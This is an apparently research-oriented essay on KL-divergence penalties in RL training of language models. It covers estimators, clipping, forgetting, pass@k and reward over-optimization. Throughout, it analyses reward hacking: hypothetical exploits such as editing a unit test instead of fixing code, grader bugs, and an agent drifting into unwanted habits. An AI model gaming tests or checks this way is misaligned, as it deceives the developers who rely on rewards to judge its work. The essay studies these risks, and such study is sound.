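The idea of penalizing a system for leaving a starting distribution comes from control theory. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) traces how this idea reached language models. In 2017, Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied the penalty to sequence models so that reinforcement learning (RL) would not erase what the models had learned from data. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models trained on human preferences, and it became a standard part of RL from human feedback (RLHF).

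In RLHF, the penalty helps protect against errors in the reward model, which learns from a limited number of human comparisons. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) points out that optimization makes these errors worse by changing which responses the reward model has to score. If a policy moves far from the reference model, it writes text unlike anything people compared, which the reward model scores less reliably. The penalty limits this movement, and it also helps the policy keep its general abilities and its ordinary use of language.

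Verifiable rewards remove part of this justification. When a program checks an answer against a known solution, whether the answer is right doesn't depend on how far the model has moved. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses such a check because reward models are prone to reward hacking. It also drops the KL term, on the grounds that RLHF tries to adjust a model without moving it far, but training a model to reason at length moves it a long way anyway, so the restriction "is not necessary".

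That argument explains why developers want the model to move away from the reference model, but it doesn't show that doing so is harmless. A check on the final answer doesn't test how the model reached it, and the check can have bugs. ByteDance and Tsinghua reduced the risk of bugs by having a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was an integer, which a program can compare without parsing formulas. Developers of coding agents can't simplify their tests this way.

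The penalty also takes memory and computation, because a developer has to keep a second copy of the model and run it on every attempt. Shah and colleagues list lower memory use among the arguments for dropping the penalty.

### Who removed it and who kept it

ByteDance and Tsinghua used DAPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, to solve 50% of the problems in AIME 2024. DeepSeek's RL had reached 47% from the same pretrained model with twice as many steps. The DAPO team also broke down its gains by technique, starting from 30% with plain GRPO, but the breakdown doesn't include removing the penalty. The results show that a developer can train a strong model without the penalty, but not that removing it helped.

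In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler recipe, running PPO without any KL term and giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They report that training was stable, and that their 32-billion-parameter model beat the model DeepSeek had trained with RL from the same base, in a tenth of the steps. They suggest that dropping the penalty could help RL scale further. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the term. According to Shah and colleagues, Prime-RL, a popular software library for RL, seems to have removed its KL term too.

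DeepSeek kept a small penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a coefficient of 0.001 for the version of R1-Zero built on Qwen-32B. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the same value for R1 itself and describes very small penalties as typical.

At β = 0.001, one unit of reward offsets the penalty for 1,000 nats of divergence from the reference model. Making a one-in-a-thousand response nearly certain adds a penalty of only 0.007 units, and doing the same for a one-in-a-trillion response adds about 0.03. GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of attempts. For scores of 0 and 1, that deviation is at most 0.5, so the penalty is at most half as strong relative to the original reward.

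Even so, a small penalty can add up over a long response. DeepSeek allowed outputs of up to 32,768 tokens. If a model drifts by 0.02 nats per token, the total penalty for a 30,000-token response is 0.6 units at β = 0.001. The penalty therefore restrains a general change of style much more than a single decisive choice, such as editing a test instead of fixing the code.

DeepSeek later stopped using the same penalty strength for every domain. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in mathematics. The same RL stage also trained the model on general tasks, which a reward model scored. If DeepSeek kept the stronger penalties for those tasks, it would be using the penalty for its original purpose, but the published account doesn't establish whether it did.

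Wang, Liu and Blanchet dropped the explicit KL penalty even with a learned reward. Their method adds a bonus to the reward to hedge against the reward model's errors, and uses KL only to track how far the policy has drifted and set the size of the hedge. In their tests, its best score from a held-out reward model was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO. But Cursor kept a KL term in 2026, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

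| Recipe | Date | Penalty for leaving the reference | Reference model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero on Qwen-32B (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Jan 2025 | β = 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| *DAPO* | Mar 2025 | None | None |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (Hu and colleagues) | Mar 2025 | None | None |
| *UloRL* | July 2025 | None | None |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Late 2025 | Varies by domain, sometimes none for mathematics | Schedule not stated with the method |
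| Composer 2 (*Composer 2 Technical Report*) | Mar 2026 | KL term, strength not stated with the method | Not stated with the method |

The table does not show a steady decline in the penalty. By March 2025, developers could already choose a very small penalty or none, and both options were still in use a year later.

### A reference that moves with the model

In the Qwen-32B run, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each replacement resets the measured distance to zero, so the penalty then limits how far the model moves from the latest reference, not how far it has moved since RL began. A 4,000-step run on this schedule would use ten references.

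If training reaches the optimum before each replacement of the reference model, the formula for the best policy implies that each period multiplies every response's probability by exp(r/β), up to normalization. Each period starts from the previous one's result, so after n periods the total factor is exp(n·r/β), the same as a single run with a fixed reference at β/n.

In the earlier example of the flawed checker, a β of 1 limited exploits to 0.03 per honest solution. If the reference were refreshed after each period and β stayed at 1, the ratio would be 1.5 after five periods, the same as for a fixed reference at β = 0.2, and 220 after ten. Real training generally stops short of the optimum within each period, so the effect should be smaller, but there is still no fixed limit on the total distance when the reference is refreshed.

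### Equal coefficients can mean unequal penalties

Computing the KL divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so developers estimate it from the model's attempts. The simplest estimator, K1, is log(π/π_ref) for each token. Another, K3, is π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π), which is never negative and varies less when the two models are close. Both give the correct divergence when averaged over the current policy's own attempts.

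A correct estimate of the penalty can still produce a wrong gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights. The gradient depends on where the developer puts the estimate. RLHF traditionally subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations of estimator and placement on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 7,500 mathematics problems and coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

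| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable training | No penalty on average, often unstable |
| K3 | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse | Wrong gradient, stable training |

Putting the k1 estimate of the KL penalty directly in the loss gives a gradient that averages zero. The gradient pushes down the probability of every sampled token with equal weight, and because the probabilities must sum to one, these pushes cancel out on average. A developer could report a penalty coefficient of 1 and have no working penalty, because the term only adds noise to the gradient.

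Using the K3 estimator in the loss, as is usual with GRPO, does pull the model back toward the reference model, but unevenly. The two right-hand columns below show how strongly one sampled token is pushed, calculated from the estimators' formulas for attempts written by the current policy. A positive number makes the token less likely, and a negative number makes it more likely.

| Token's probability compared with the reference | K3 in the loss | Correct token-level KL gradient |
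| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 times higher | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 times lower | −999 | −6.9 |

When K3 is used in the loss, it pushes very hard to bring back tokens that the model has nearly abandoned. But its push against tokens that were rare under the reference model and have become common never exceeds 1, however rare they were. A newly learned exploit would consist of these newly common tokens, so the standard implementation is weakest where a penalty would matter most for optimization pressure.

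DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects this by multiplying the K3 estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the attempt. The gradient then matches the right-hand column when the two policies are the same. DeepSeek said it made the change for stability, because the huge weights on abandoned tokens produced noisy updates that degraded the model's output. But the correction also strengthens the push against new behavior. For the same model, DeepSeek reported that some domains do better with little or no penalty.

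Cursor chose K1 for a related reason. The variance of K3 becomes extremely large when the two distributions are far apart. This choice suggests that Cursor expected its policy to move far enough from the reference model for this to matter. Cursor's explanation doesn't include whether the estimate goes into the reward or the loss. According to Shah and colleagues' analysis, that determines whether K1 restrains the model at all.

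### What still limits each update

Without a penalty, training still has safeguards against sudden changes. The best known is clipping, which both PPO and GRPO use. It takes the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the attempt. Once this ratio leaves a set range, the objective stops rewarding further movement in that direction.

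Hu and colleagues set the clipping range at 0.8 to 1.2. The DAPO team raised the upper limit to 1.28 because the usual limit holds back unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. At 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. In early runs with the standard range, the model's attempts at some problems became nearly identical. The higher limit kept them more varied and also lets training reinforce rare behavior faster.

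Clipping limits each round of training separately, because the developer generates new attempts with the updated policy and measures the probability ratio against that policy. If a token starts with a probability of 0.01 and gains the full 20% in every round, its probability passes 0.9 after 25 rounds. At 28% per round, this takes 19 rounds. A token that starts at one in a million would need only 76 rounds at 20% and 56 at 28%. DeepSeek-V3.2 went through thousands of RL steps.

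Clipping should have almost no effect in Open-Reasoner-Zero, because Hu and colleagues update the policy exactly once for each batch of attempts. When they compute that update, the current policy is still the model that wrote the attempts, so the ratio is 1 apart from small numerical differences.

The remaining limit is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. Both DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero use a learning rate of one millionth. With their optimizer, a weight typically moves by at most about that much per update, or roughly 0.001 over the 1,200 steps of Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter run. This limits the total change, but the limit grows with every step, so a developer can move the weights further by training for longer.

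Other safeguards deal with stale attempts. Developers often generate a large batch and then make several updates from it, so by the last update the attempts come from an outdated policy. DeepSeek discards an attempt if it scored below its group's average and the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated it. It still trains on stale attempts that scored well. Cursor reduces staleness with quick weight updates, some of which arrive in the middle of an attempt.

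All of these measures compare the policy with a recent version of itself, and so do some methods called KL regularization. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), for example, tests a KL term that measures distance from the policy that generated the attempts, as an alternative to its own limit on updates. A training report can therefore mention KL regularization even if the developer never compares the model with its starting point.

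KL divergence from the reference model can also grow faster than the number of steps, because for small movements it is roughly proportional to the square of the distance. A hundred steps of 0.0001 nats each come to about 0.01 nats if their directions are unrelated, but to about 1 nat if they all point the same way. A reward that consistently favors one kind of behavior tends to push the steps in the same direction. But RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that RL on a model's own attempts has some tendency to find solutions close to the starting model, even without a penalty.

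### Does the penalty improve training?

In Shah and colleagues' main experiments, models trained with either stable combination scored lower as the penalty's weight, β, rose, both on the mathematics they trained for and on college-level science questions. In a further test, Qwen3-4B learned to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, and it did best when trained with no penalty.

The implementation of the penalty also affected scores. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on the science questions with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. Some of the drop in scores attributed to a penalty may therefore come from using the wrong gradient. But scores also fell as β rose with K1 in the reward, the correct version, so a better implementation does not remove the trade-off between a stronger penalty and higher scores.

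The penalty did help when attempts were stale. Large RL runs often update the model while other machines are still generating attempts with older weights, so that no chips sit idle. Shah and colleagues reproduced this with attempts up to 20 updates old. Training became unstable without a penalty, but either stable combination kept it steady with a coefficient of only 0.005. Cursor also trains asynchronously, so it has a reason unrelated to exploits for keeping a KL term.

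In *ARMOR*, a study of longer training, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, which has no penalty for leaving the reference model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked and then fell while the training reward kept rising. The model had learned patterns that worked on the training problems but carried over badly to others. It had not exploited a difference between the reward and the test, because both used the same kind of answer check.

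They then resumed training from the best checkpoint with four different penalty coefficients. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. They used the best checkpoint as the reference model because performance deteriorated rapidly when they used the original pretrained model.

Their explanation is that the penalty for dropping a behavior is very small. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by two methods equally often, and the trained model uses one of them 99.9% of the time. The penalized divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is then about 0.69 nats, which is already close to its maximum of log 2, reached when the second method disappears entirely. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is 2.8 nats and grows without limit as the second method becomes rarer. In the experiments, a higher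 β sharply reduced the penalized divergence but reduced the opposite one much less.

This explanation fits some of their runs better than others. The main runs used the K3 estimator in the loss, and Shah and colleagues show that its token-level gradient follows the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which does penalize a model for abandoning what the reference model did. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with an estimator whose gradient is correct and found the same pattern. The evidence that weak penalties fail is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

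As a remedy, they include one correct solution that the reference wrote in each group of attempts at a problem, and they train a mixture of the current policy and the reference. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 37% to 43% for the first model and from 37% to 48% for Qwen3-8B-Base. They chose the checkpoints that scored best on that same test, which probably inflates these figures. On AIME 2025, the gains were 3 and 6 percentage points. Even this form of restraint worked better when they reset the reference every 80 to 160 steps.

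These studies give developers good reasons to use a small penalty, a moving reference or no reference at all. They don't test what happens when a model can earn reward by cheating, since the training problems had answers that a program could check reliably. Cursor's experience is closer to that case. During RL, its agent began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times used only the terminal and none of its other tools. Cursor's KL term, whatever its strength, did not prevent these habits, and the company responded by adding rewards to discourage unwanted behavior.

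### What the largest developers disclose

None of the coefficients or refresh schedules above comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the trend is documented only for published recipes. In March 2025, the DAPO team complained that OpenAI's post about o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 concealed key details of how the models were trained. DeepSeek's report now has an appendix with some of R1's training settings.

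Outsiders can't infer undisclosed penalty settings from a model's performance, because DeepSeek with a small penalty and the DAPO team with none reached similar scores from the same pretrained model. The leading closed developers have the same incentives as the open ones: better scores, lower memory use and steadier asynchronous training. The first two favor removing the penalty and the third favors keeping a small one, so outsiders can't tell from incentives alone which the closed developers chose.

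## How far does reinforcement learning move a model when little holds it back?

Reinforcement learning (RL) tends to keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty, because the model learns only from attempts it already makes. Several groups have found this in short runs on small and medium-sized models. It is less clear whether this holds in the much longer runs at leading companies. A model can also stay close to its starting point on its training task while changing a lot elsewhere.

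### Learning a new task without losing old ones

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on the new task and on unrelated abilities such as common-sense reasoning, following instructions and writing code.

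When models trained with RL and models trained on examples reached the same skill on the new task, the RL models had lost less of their earlier abilities. Their scores on older tests barely changed as they improved on the new task. The other models' scores on those tests fell steadily, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop on the older tests.

How much a model forgot depended closely on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. The best predictor was KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows when the trained model gives low probability to outputs that the starting model, π_ref, often produced. To test this over many runs, the researchers built a toy problem in which a small network labels handwritten digits, and any even label counts as correct for an even digit. There, a curve based on KL divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across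 both methods, compared with 34% for the total size of the weight changes. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

RL's advantage seems to come from the solution it reaches rather than from the algorithm itself. In the toy problem, the researchers worked out which fully correct labels were closest to the starting model's own answers. A network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained with RL.

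*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2026) found the same contrast in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B learned Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. RL raised its accuracy by 60 percentage points without lowering its average score on other tasks, which included two safety tests. Imitating a larger model's answers raised its accuracy by only 26 points and lowered its average score on the other tasks by 36 points. On a separate test of chat quality, the model's win rate against GPT-4 was about 42% both before and after RL, but zero after imitation.

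Chen and colleagues also ran RL with and without a KL penalty of 0.05. The balance of gains and losses was much the same, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They credit on-policy data, meaning attempts the current model has just produced, rather than the penalty. When they trained a model to imitate its own correct answers and generated new ones before each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing.

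Their figures support a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues found, with a correlation of 0.52 across all models, methods and tasks. The table gives their results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

| Task | Training method | KL from the starting model | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Imitating a larger model | 9.2 | 11.9 |
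| General knowledge | Imitating its own earlier answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge | RL | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Countdown | Imitating a larger model | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Countdown | Imitating its own earlier answers | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown | RL | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Within each task, RL moved the model least and did the least damage. But across tasks, a divergence of 35 on Countdown came with almost no damage, while a divergence of 3 on general knowledge came with a drop of 14 points. Differences in response length may explain part of this. The RL runs in the table used the penalty coefficient of 0.05, 50 times the one DeepSeek gave for its Qwen-32B run, so a divergence of 35 is possible even under a fairly strong penalty.

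### Why on-policy training stays close

Suppose the starting model solves a problem with probability p. A policy that always solves it must put all its probability on correct responses. The closest such policy, q, keeps the starting model's relative preferences among those responses, so q(y) = π_ref(y)/p. For any policy π that is always correct:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ q) + log(1/p)

The first term on the right is zero only when π equals q, so the shortest possible distance is log(1/p). That is 2.3 nats if the starting model succeeds once in ten attempts, and 13.8 nats if it succeeds once in a million.

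Drawing responses from the starting model and keeping only the correct ones produces samples from q. RL does something similar at each step with the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward and under idealized conditions, this kind of training converges to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent. Imitating example answers has no such tendency. If the examples use a method that the model would use once in a million attempts, the model has to move 13.8 nats to match them, even if it could have reached perfect accuracy with its usual method by moving only 2.3 nats.

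One result in the table doesn't fit this account well. Qwen moved a long way and forgot a lot when it imitated its own earlier correct answers, even though those answers were samples from q. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues drew only five answers per prompt and trained on them twice, so the model could memorize those answers without learning the whole distribution. RL avoids this by generating new attempts as the model changes.

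The closest solution isn't always the one the developer wants. In the earlier example of a hard programming task, the starting model finds the exploit 100 times as often as the honest solution, and the closest always-rewarded policy keeps that ratio. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme result from a mathematical model, in which a policy trained without any KL term ends up using only the rewarded strategies that were most common at the start. A common strategy appears in more attempts and so receives more reinforcement, which makes it more common still. Under that model, the exploit would completely replace the honest solution on the programming task.

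On-policy training also doesn't guarantee a stable run. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the KL penalty easily led to collapse, while a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, describes runs in which progress stalled and divergence from the reference model suddenly jumped, even though the objective included a KL term. The remedy was to replace the reference model and restart the optimizer.

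An explicit penalty can also hold a model much closer to its reference model than on-policy training alone does. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, the developers of Skywork-OR1 found that a KL penalty quickly pulled their model almost all the way back to the reference. Its scores on AIME 2024 then stopped improving, and they dropped the penalty. The penalty had evidently kept the model from moving as far as training would otherwise have taken it.

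### How many weights change

RL also appears to leave most of a model's weights almost unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares published models from before and after RL or related preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001, compared with only 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. The models trained without a KL penalty fell in the middle of the range for RL, so the penalty doesn't explain why so few weights changed.

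The most important case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which still had 86% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 RL steps. The other 14% amounts to about 94 billion weights, since DeepSeek-V3, the model it started from, has 671 billion parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread through almost every part of the models they examined. In two smaller experiments, they retrained the starting model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The result was nearly identical to the model trained with all its weights, so the remaining weights had contributed almost nothing to the training.

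Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the weights stay unchanged because of rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. For a weight near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart. The RL recipes described earlier use a learning rate of one millionth, and an update of that size is more than 100 times smaller than this gap, so the stored weight doesn't change. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the model performed just as well and the pattern of unchanged weights disappeared.

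The unchanged weights in R1-Zero are therefore better evidence that the updates were small than that RL targets a special part of the network. Learning rates probably also explain some of the contrast with imitation. Cheng and colleagues, for example, used a rate 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for RL. We can infer little about behavior from the number of unchanged weights. In the toy problem, large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot.

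### Does RL create abilities or bring them out?

If RL only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, the pretrained model should find the same solutions given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem that the model solves with probability p. A problem that the model solves once in 200 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.5% and a pass@256 of 72%. Pass@k can therefore reveal abilities that barely affect an average score, though a high pass@k doesn't help someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded.

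*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with up to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with a single attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. This also happened with the model the DAPO team trained without a KL penalty. On AIME 2024, it was far ahead of its pretrained model with a single attempt but fell behind when both had enough attempts.

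RL can raise average pass@1 while lowering pass@k because changes in the two measures can come from different problems. For example, a pretrained model might solve one problem on a two-problem test 50% of the time and the other 1% of the time. If RL raises the first rate to 99% and lowers the second to 0.01%, average pass@1 rises from about 26% to 50%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51% because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

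Yue and colleagues tracked both measures over a run on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 for testing.

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. After that, accuracy kept rising quickly on the training problems but barely rose on new ones, while the number of test problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell faster. In another run, adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This weak penalty therefore did not protect the model's rarer solutions, which fits the earlier point that the usual KL term penalizes a model only slightly for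 abandoning a behavior.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the pretrained models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer about 64% of the time. So Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the pretrained model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved. In five of the six clear cases on AIME, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Programming is a better test because a program is unlikely to pass a set of unit tests by luck, and the results were similar. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the RL model solved, plus four others.

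Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL does not produce new reasoning patterns. They suggest that there are so many possible texts that an attempt far from what the pretrained model usually writes is almost always nonsense and earns no reward. In their experiments, training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve. Their more detailed evidence that the RL model's solutions were already likely under the pretrained model comes from only two AIME problems.

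Mingjie Liu and colleagues concluded the opposite in *ProRL* (2025), reporting that prolonged RL lets a model solve problems that its starting model could not. According to Cheng and colleagues, the largest gains came on tasks where the starting model had rarely succeeded. These are also the tasks where a pretrained model has the fewest solutions to lose.

Cheng and colleagues revisited the dispute in 2026 with Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B and found support for both sides. After 200 steps of RL on mathematics problems, Qwen's pass@1 usually rose and its pass@1024 usually fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the starting model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems, the change in pass@1024 on a programming test reversed.

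They also compared how Qwen solved 240 problems, with 16 attempts at each before RL and 16 after. The average number of distinct methods per problem fell from 3.2 to 2.7, but 12.7% of the later answers used a method that appeared in none of the 16 earlier attempts at the same problem. On one programming problem, all 16 earlier attempts compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later ones used a faster binary search. A method can be missing from the earlier attempts without being new to the model. One that the starting model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 attempts 44% of the time, and Qwen had already used binary search on other problems.

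Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a model can gain or lose coverage just by changing how often it uses strategies it already has. Pass@k at large k depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in k attempts. RL can raise pass@k by making the right strategy for those problems more common, or lower it by favoring a different strategy. So neither the gains reported in *ProRL* and on BoxNet nor the losses that Yue and colleagues found prove whether RL can create new strategies.

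The dispute is also partly about what counts as new. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that RL mostly sharpens existing abilities, but that prolonged RL, or RL on gradually harder tasks, can go further by combining skills the model already has into new strategies. Such combinations can be extremely rare at first. If a solution takes five steps and the pretrained model gets each one right 1% of the time, the whole solution will appear about once in 10 billion attempts, so RL on the full task would probably never find it. But if earlier training on shorter tasks raises each step to 50%, the whole solution will appear about once in 32 attempts, and RL can reinforce it.

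The same arithmetic applies to exploits, so a model may find the one-in-a-trillion exploit from the earlier example if each part of it earns some reward on its own or is useful in honest work. On-policy training limits how far a model can move in one step, but not how far it can move over many small steps.

In OpenAI's post on log-perplexity, Jakub Pachocki takes a similar view of frontier models, in which RL elicits abilities that pretraining created. His main example is step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 could already use productively and which OpenAI then developed to make its reasoning models. He doesn't report a test like pass@k that would separate what pretraining supplied from what RL added. He concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its log-perplexity, so his preferred measure can't separate the two contributions either.

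GPT-5.2 and GPT-4 had about the same log-perplexity but very different abilities. If elicitation explains that whole difference, developers can get a very wide range of behavior from pretrained models of similar quality. So even if the elicitation view is right about where abilities come from, it puts little limit on how differently a model might act after RL.

### What a small KL divergence can miss

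KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when an important behavior has become much more common. Suppose the probability of an exploit rises 10,000-fold, from one in a million to one in a hundred, and every other response becomes slightly less likely in proportion. KL(π_ref ‖ π), the direction that best predicts forgetting, is then only 0.01 nats. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the direction developers usually penalize, is 0.08 nats. If only one task in a hundred allowed the exploit, the average over all tasks would be even smaller.

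Knowing how far a model moved on the training task also doesn't put a limit on how much it may have changed on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the two are related, but they measured change on other tasks by how well the models still did on standard tests. A model could keep its scores in common-sense reasoning and programming while becoming more willing to edit a unit test or mislead a user. Broad misbehavior learned from reward hacking would be such a change.

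RL does not always preserve a model's existing abilities, even as measured by ordinary tests. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL caused forgetting once the new task differed enough from what the model already did. Both findings matter for companies that train one model on many kinds of tasks, some very unlike its pretraining data.

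The experiments are also much smaller than the training runs that matter most. Shenfeld and colleagues used language models with 3 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues used models with up to 8 billion. Yue and colleagues tracked a run of 450 steps, and Cheng and colleagues compared their models after 200 steps, while R1-Zero was trained for more than 8,000. Leading developers may also run several RL stages in a row. Each stage would favor solutions close to the model it started from, which may already be some distance from the pretrained model.

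None of these studies measured KL divergence over a long run of a frontier-scale model. The closest measurement is the count of unchanged weights in R1-Zero, which does not measure behavior. Shenfeld and colleagues say that the link between KL divergence and forgetting is unknown at that scale. A developer has both the pretrained and final models, so it could fill much of this gap without collecting new training data. It could publish the divergence between them in both directions, at several points in training, on tasks the training did not cover.

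## When does harder optimization of an imperfect reward make behavior worse?

Harder optimization makes behavior worse once it starts to favor responses that score well because of errors in the reward. With a learned reward model, real quality tends to improve, level off and then decline as training moves the model further from its starting point. On coding tasks the change can be more sudden, because a single trick for passing the tests without solving the problem may work on almost every task. More reinforcement learning (RL) makes both problems more likely, but the flaws in the reward seem to matter at least as much as the amount of training.

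### The over-optimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in their place and treated its scores as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 comparisons between responses with this model and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. Then they optimized a language model against each smaller model as a proxy for the true reward.

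The proxy score kept rising while the true score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The true reward followed one curve under best-of-n and another under RL:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, α measures how fast true reward improves at first, and β (which is not the KL penalty weight) measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

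With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 5, where the true reward is 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 10. The answers selected at d = 10 are no better than a random answer from the original model, although their proxy scores are higher than ever. These two points correspond to KL divergences of 25 and 100 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. A peak appears within that range only if β is more than about 0.16 times α, which means a worse proxy than the one in this example.

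The RL curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. RL takes more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the model and to make it worse. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because a small change can alter behavior a great deal if it is well aimed, and a large one may be unrelated to the reward. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves were much more alike, and RL reached the higher peak.

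The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results at 60,000 well. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same. This is more surprising, because a more capable model might be expected to exploit a flawed proxy sooner. Both models were small and answered single prompts, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can inspect the code that grades them.

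*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. The RL formula also fits these methods, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve.

### Why some errors do more damage than others

Optimizing an imperfect reward harder does not always make behavior improve and then decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant doesn't change how answers rank, so choosing the best of more answers can't systematically make behavior worse. The paper also cites work on selection at inference time that found other patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

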